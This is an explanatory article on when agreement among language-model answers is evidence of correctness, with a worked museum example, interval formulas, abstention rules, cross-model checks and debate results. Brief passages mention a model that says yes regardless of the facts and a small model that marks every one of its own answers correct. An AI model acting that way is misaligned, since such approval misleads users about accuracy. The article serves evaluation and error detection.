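A second matching report is evidence that the instrument is reliable, because an instrument that reports at random would probably have given conflicting reports. This makes both reports more credible. It helps most when the instrument was doubtful to begin with and when a random instrument would rarely give a positive report.

An answer like 47 meets the second condition, because a tree that produced numbers at random would rarely reach it twice. If $a$ is close to zero and the tree is more likely unreliable than reliable, repeating the first decomposition would give better evidence than trying the second.

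Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources are seldom random. Someone who uses the prices of two kinds of fish in Rotterdam to study French unemployment will get the same irrelevant correlation every time the computer calculates it. Claveau therefore replaces the randomizer with a source that is biased in a fixed direction. A second report from such a source always matches the first, so it adds no evidence. The table shows the effect of this change when the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and $r$ and $a$ are both 20%.

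| An unreliable source is | One report | Two reports, same source | Two reports, different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| Biased in a fixed direction | 69% | 69% | 84% |

In Claveau's version, two fully independent sources are always better than one. Some exceptions return when the sources are partly independent, but only if each has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In some of these cases, a second positive report lowers confidence because it makes a shared bias more likely.

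Language models make both random and fixed errors. An arithmetic slip in a sampled path is close to random, so running the same decomposition again will probably expose it. Leaving out the second ferry operator is a fixed bias of that decomposition, and only a different one will expose it. A misread question can be a fixed bias of the model, in which case neither repeating the decomposition nor changing it will help. At temperature zero, every error is fixed for a given prompt, so a repeat reveals nothing new. It is therefore usually better to use a second call on a different decomposition. This fits the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which four votes from four solution plans did about as well as sixteen from one.

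Bovens and Hartmann also consider a single instrument that tests several consequences of a hypothesis. A second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis if the instrument is probably unreliable, tends to give positive reports when unreliable, and tests consequences that would be surprising even if the hypothesis were true. A model that answers yes to most questions is such an instrument. If someone asks it to confirm the ferry's opening date, then its closing date, then the name of its captain, each new yes makes it more likely that the model is answering yes regardless of the facts.

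### When agreement carries weight

Agreement across decompositions is strong evidence only if incorrect decompositions would probably have given different answers from each other. Two decompositions that both reach 47 are more convincing than two that both reach "yes", because there are many possible wrong numbers and two mistaken decompositions are unlikely to land on the same one by chance. That advantage disappears if mistakes tend to produce the same wrong number.

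Schupbach's argument implies that the new decomposition should also be able to reveal the error the old one is most likely to contain. If that error is likely to be in the arithmetic, a different calculation is enough. If it is likely to be in a date, the new decomposition needs another source for the date. If the meaning of the question is in doubt, someone has to settle that separately. Repeating the same decomposition protects only against errors that vary from run to run, as Claveau's fish-price example shows.

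Whatever the trees have in common needs separate support, because Levins's defense of robustness doesn't extend to this common core. The chance of a persistent error limits how reliable agreement can be. In the model, two matching trees are right 85% of the time if that chance is 10%. They would be right 96% of the time if it were 2%, which is about the rate that *LLMs as a Jury* found for four models on one test. Trees from a single language model probably share errors more often than that.

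Finally, the trees should not agree more than their usual accuracy would predict. If trees normally fail on one in five questions of a certain kind, ten identical answers need an explanation. The question may be unusually easy, or something may be forcing the trees to the same answer, as with the Roman pot.

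## How can a user check whether a majority deserves trust?

A user can estimate how often the answers in a vote repeat the same error by keeping a record of votes on questions with known answers, since a single round of voting doesn't provide enough information. The user can build this record in five steps.

1. Collect questions at random from the intended use, and have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers write the correct ones.
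2. Run the vote on every question and record the error rate at each agreement rate.
3. Spend the same budget on resampling one prompt, and compare the two votes question by question.
4. Count how often the wrong answers match.
5. Decide which answers to accept automatically, when to give no answer, and when to look for evidence outside the model.

### Building the record

Suppose a museum wants a model to answer visitors' questions about old ferry lines. A historian writes the correct answers to 200 past questions, and the model answers each question using five different decompositions.

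| Decompositions that agree | Questions | Majority answer wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 120 | 18 | 15% | 10% to 22% |
| Four | 35 | 10 | 29% | 16% to 45% |
| Three or fewer | 45 | 27 | 60% | 45% to 73% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula for a proportion,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

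where $\hat p$ is the observed error rate, $n$ is the number of questions in the row, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for small samples. If a row had 20 questions and no errors, it would give an interval of zero width, as if errors were impossible, while Wilson's formula gives 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 15 questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% intervals from the bootstrap, another common method, contained the true value only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson's. Both formulas treat the questions as separate. If many of them concern the same ferry line, the real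 uncertainty is larger.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) describes a procedure for the comparison with resampling that takes little compute. The user draws 16 samples per question, forms votes of different sizes from that pool, and plots their accuracy against the tokens they use. A decomposition vote that uses 6,000 tokens per question has to beat the resampling curve at 6,000 tokens. However, the token counts reported by a commercial service can be unreliable, so *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* matches the requested thinking budgets instead. A user who mainly cares about cost can compare the methods at equal cost in dollars.

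Suppose that at equal cost the museum's decomposition vote is right on 145 questions and the resampling vote on 139. The comparison depends on the 24 questions that only one of them got right, 15 for decomposition and 9 for resampling. Twenty-four flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 31% of the time, so the museum has no good evidence that decomposition helps. In Mirzaei's comparisons on 150 questions, the standard error of such a difference was between 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points. A test of this size would therefore usually miss a gain as small as the 1.6 points Hi-Q got from three decompositions.

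The museum then compares the 120 unanimous answers with the resampling vote. Suppose the vote matches 97 of the 102 right answers and 13 of the 18 wrong ones. Agreement is then only about 1.3 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so it is weak evidence that an answer is right. The 13 repeated errors are worth checking for a common cause, such as one unreliable town history. A graph of the reasoning steps can make that cause faster to find.

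### What would automatic acceptance let through?

If the next 1,000 questions resemble the first 200, three simple rules would give roughly these results.

| Accept the answer if | Accepted | Wrong among them | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the most votes | 1,000 | 275 | 0 |
| At least four decompositions agree | 775 | 140 | 225 |
| All five agree | 600 | 90 | 400 |

Even the strictest rule lets through about a third of all errors. The interval for its error rate corresponds to about 58 to 135 wrong answers among the 600.

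Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar pattern on 800 financial questions. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each question, for example with reworded text or reordered options, and scored the agreement between the answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8. About 90% of all answers scored that high, so wrong answers did so less often than correct ones. By the study's counts, accepting only these high-agreement answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, which is useful but leaves most of the errors.

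Zhang and colleagues advise testing a small labeled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. They also propose reporting three figures: the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that the rule accepts, and the share of wrong answers that stay the same in every version of a question. For the museum's strictest rule, the first two are 15% and 33%. Measuring the third would require asking each question in several versions.

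If the museum needs a guarantee, it can start from a target error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses labeled questions to compute an upper bound on the error rate at each possible threshold. It then chooses the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target, or reports that the target is unattainable if there is none.

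Suppose the museum decides in advance to accept only unanimous answers and wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of them are wrong. With 120 labeled answers, an exact calculation allows no more than six errors. The museum has 18, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 21%, well above the 10% limit. Trying several thresholds requires a stricter bound for each, since one of them may look good by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but their printed algorithm omits it.

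The guarantee also applies only if future questions come from the same source as the labeled ones and the model and its settings stay the same. Althoubi changed only one setting, whether a model's reasoning mode was on, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers were more likely to match with the mode on. The museum should therefore repeat its test if the question source, model or settings change.

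Users may be unable to set a stricter agreement threshold when most votes are already unanimous. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) studied software calls by AI agents and found that agreement became much worse at separating right calls from wrong ones as a model's samples became more uniform. In experiments in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), even the 10% of answers with the highest agreement among ten samples were only 87% accurate.

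The right rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The museum might accept unanimous answers to casual questions, with a note that they can be wrong, and decline to answer when three or fewer decompositions agree. It should consult the archive for the cases in between and for anything it prints on a sign.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The errors that pass such a rule are hard to detect from the model's own behavior. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if a model's greedy answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. The paper counts these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent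 errors, which look like confident knowledge, therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. They measured each by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with a fifth row for a detector that adds a second model.

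| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Disagreement among samples fails, almost by definition, to detect self-consistent errors. If every sample repeats an error, disagreement is as low as it can be, so the error looks at least as safe as any correct answer. The probe, trained on labeled answers to another set of questions, does better, but even inside the model, self-consistent errors look more like correct answers than other errors do.

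In the last row, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe examines the second model's internal activity. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models often make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is much lower than the 60% rate of matching wrong answers on one public leaderboard, partly because the denominator for the 9.6% includes questions that Llama got right.

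The second model's size seems to matter more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe of that model alone scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 with another Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. With models of at least 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 and 0.879, respectively. All these probes need labeled training data and access to the models' internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

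### What can a second model reveal without labels?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without training a detector. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the program records the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. The score is the *perplexity*,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

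where $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 it is 10, a sign that the second model would have expected a different answer. Reading an answer in this way costs much less than having the second model write its own.

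On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked about as well on MMLU and far better on GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. But the second model in these pairs was more accurate than the first, often by a wide margin, so a user who already knew this would usually do better to use the second model's answer.

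The signal disappears when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Perplexity can also penalize a correct answer for unusual wording.

Spreading a fixed number of samples over several models can detect errors better than drawing them all from one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ten samples from one model with two from each of five models from different companies. Disagreement across the five models was, on average, a better guide to errors on all ten tasks. The improvement was largest on HotpotQA, where AUROC rose by 0.15, and small on GSM8K. If a system declined to answer the least certain fifth of the HotpotQA questions, its accuracy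 on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. Disagreement is a poor sign of error on tasks with many good answers, such as summarization, because two models can differ and both be right.

A different model is also a better check on newer systems. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on clicking the right point on a screen. A second call to GPT-6.1 disagreed with only 4 of the first call's 23 errors, while a call to a different model disagreed with 14.

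The museum can measure this effect for its own questions. Suppose a model from another family gives the same answer on 94 of the 102 right unanimous answers and on 6 of the 18 wrong ones. It is then 2.8 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, compared with 1.3 times for resampling. If the museum accepts only the answers this model agrees with, it keeps 100 answers, of which 6% are wrong (95% interval 3% to 12%), and sends eight right answers to review. If the museum tried several models and kept the best, it should estimate the error rate again on new questions.

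A user can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens, the *consistency floor*, is therefore a lower bound on how often both models accept a false claim. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of these they also accept the true one. The check finds those six shared errors but misses the other four, in which both models reject the true claim, because without the correct answers these look the same as agreement on the truth.

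A low floor does not prove safety, because two models can be consistently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labeled claims to find false claims that both models accept. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset but only 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets, so the museum would have to train such a detector on its own questions.

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a faulty translation that a system had accepted without any warning. The developers found the fault only because a second model, which they were trying for its lower cost, gave a different result. They knew from the disagreement where to look, though not which model was right.

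### Evidence from outside the models

A different model may have learned the same mistake, so the museum sometimes needs evidence that doesn't come from a model. One option is to give the model a copy of the town history in which the ferry opened in 1925 instead of 1921. A tree that subtracts the opening year from the closing year of 1968 should then answer 43 instead of 47. If it still answers 47, it probably didn't take the opening year from the document. This test shows which trees depend on the document, but only a separate source, such as the ferry company's accounts, can show whether 1921 is correct.

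Adding text to a question isn't enough if the text has no bearing on the error. When Zhang and colleagues added true background facts to their questions, 9.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's results were still wrong with high agreement, compared with about 5% across all ten kinds of change.

An executable test can be better evidence that a program is correct than any number of votes. Suppose five models each write a program to calculate ferry fares, and all five programs mistakenly charge children the full price. Comparing the programs won't reveal the error because they all agree, but a test with a child's ticket will. Someone has to think of testing that case, so how much a user can trust a program that passes depends on the quality of its tests.

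A proof checker goes further, because it checks every step of a formal proof instead of a few examples. One valid proof is enough, however many other attempts fail, so no majority is needed. Whether splitting the problem helps to find that proof depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better without it. A checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended, so if all the trees translate a question into the wrong statement, it will accept a valid proof of that statement.

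### Can a model check its own answer?

Asking the model to review its answer is easier than finding outside evidence, but the review may add no information. In screen-reading tests in *From Seeing to Reporting*, models that edited their own drafts confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. Their approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change a user's confidence. On a different image task, self-review helped two of three models.

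Mirzaei compared several forms of self-review with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH-500, using the same number of generated tokens for each. Sampling was more accurate in all 18 comparisons, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. One form of self-review had the model choose the best of its own eight samples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a vote over the same samples was 8.0 and 11.3 points more accurate on the two tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Methods that rewrote an answer were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind sampling with the larger model.

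One of these methods retries a problem only if the model marks its first answer as wrong. The smallest model marked every answer as correct, so it never retried, which is the only reason the method looked efficient. A user should therefore record how often the review rejects an answer and how often those rejections are correct.

A user might choose a model whose reviews match its answers, hoping that it is safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this *generator–evaluator agreement* for ten models on 491 concepts. They call it self-consistency, but it is unrelated to voting. For example, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then to answer the new question. They compared the results with how often the models repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in medical answers.

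Models with higher generator–evaluator agreement repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.2 in agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. But this pattern appeared only in comparisons between models, and the study included just ten. Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. The link was also much weaker without one test, which measures whether a model recognizes its own incomplete reasoning. A tendency to approve everything could also raise a model's agreement score. The study gives no reason to choose a model because it agrees with itself, though it doesn't show that consistency causes medical mistakes.

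### Does it help if models discuss their answers?

Discussion can add information if the models start with different answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested groups made up of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, the consensus was typically off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.8 for the average of their first estimates. Discussion also beat averaging when the models reviewed research papers and forecast football results.

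Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tested them. In all three tasks, the best single model beat the mixed groups' consensus. Gemini was best at counting disks and forecasting football, and Claude at reviewing papers. Discussion is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task, and the museum could use its labeled questions to find out.

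These experiments compare discussion with averaging the same models' first answers, but not with using the extra tokens to sample more answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with extra sampling for 23 small models. Three rounds of debate among three agents did no better than a vote of nine independent samples on any of four tasks, and did 2.3 points worse on common-sense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each agent has to read the others' messages. Even so, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the majorities that were wrong in the first round, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%.

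Other comparisons also found small differences. In 96 comparisons that *PACE* (2026) collected, multi-agent systems scored on average 0.7 points lower than a single agent with the same number of thinking tokens. In another set of experiments, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with similar compute.

A user who has models discuss a question should first record each model's separate answer. When the models rated research papers again after their discussion, the new ratings exactly matched the group's consensus on 82 of 100 papers. Agreement after a discussion mostly reflects what the models have read from each other, so their answers no longer count as separate votes.
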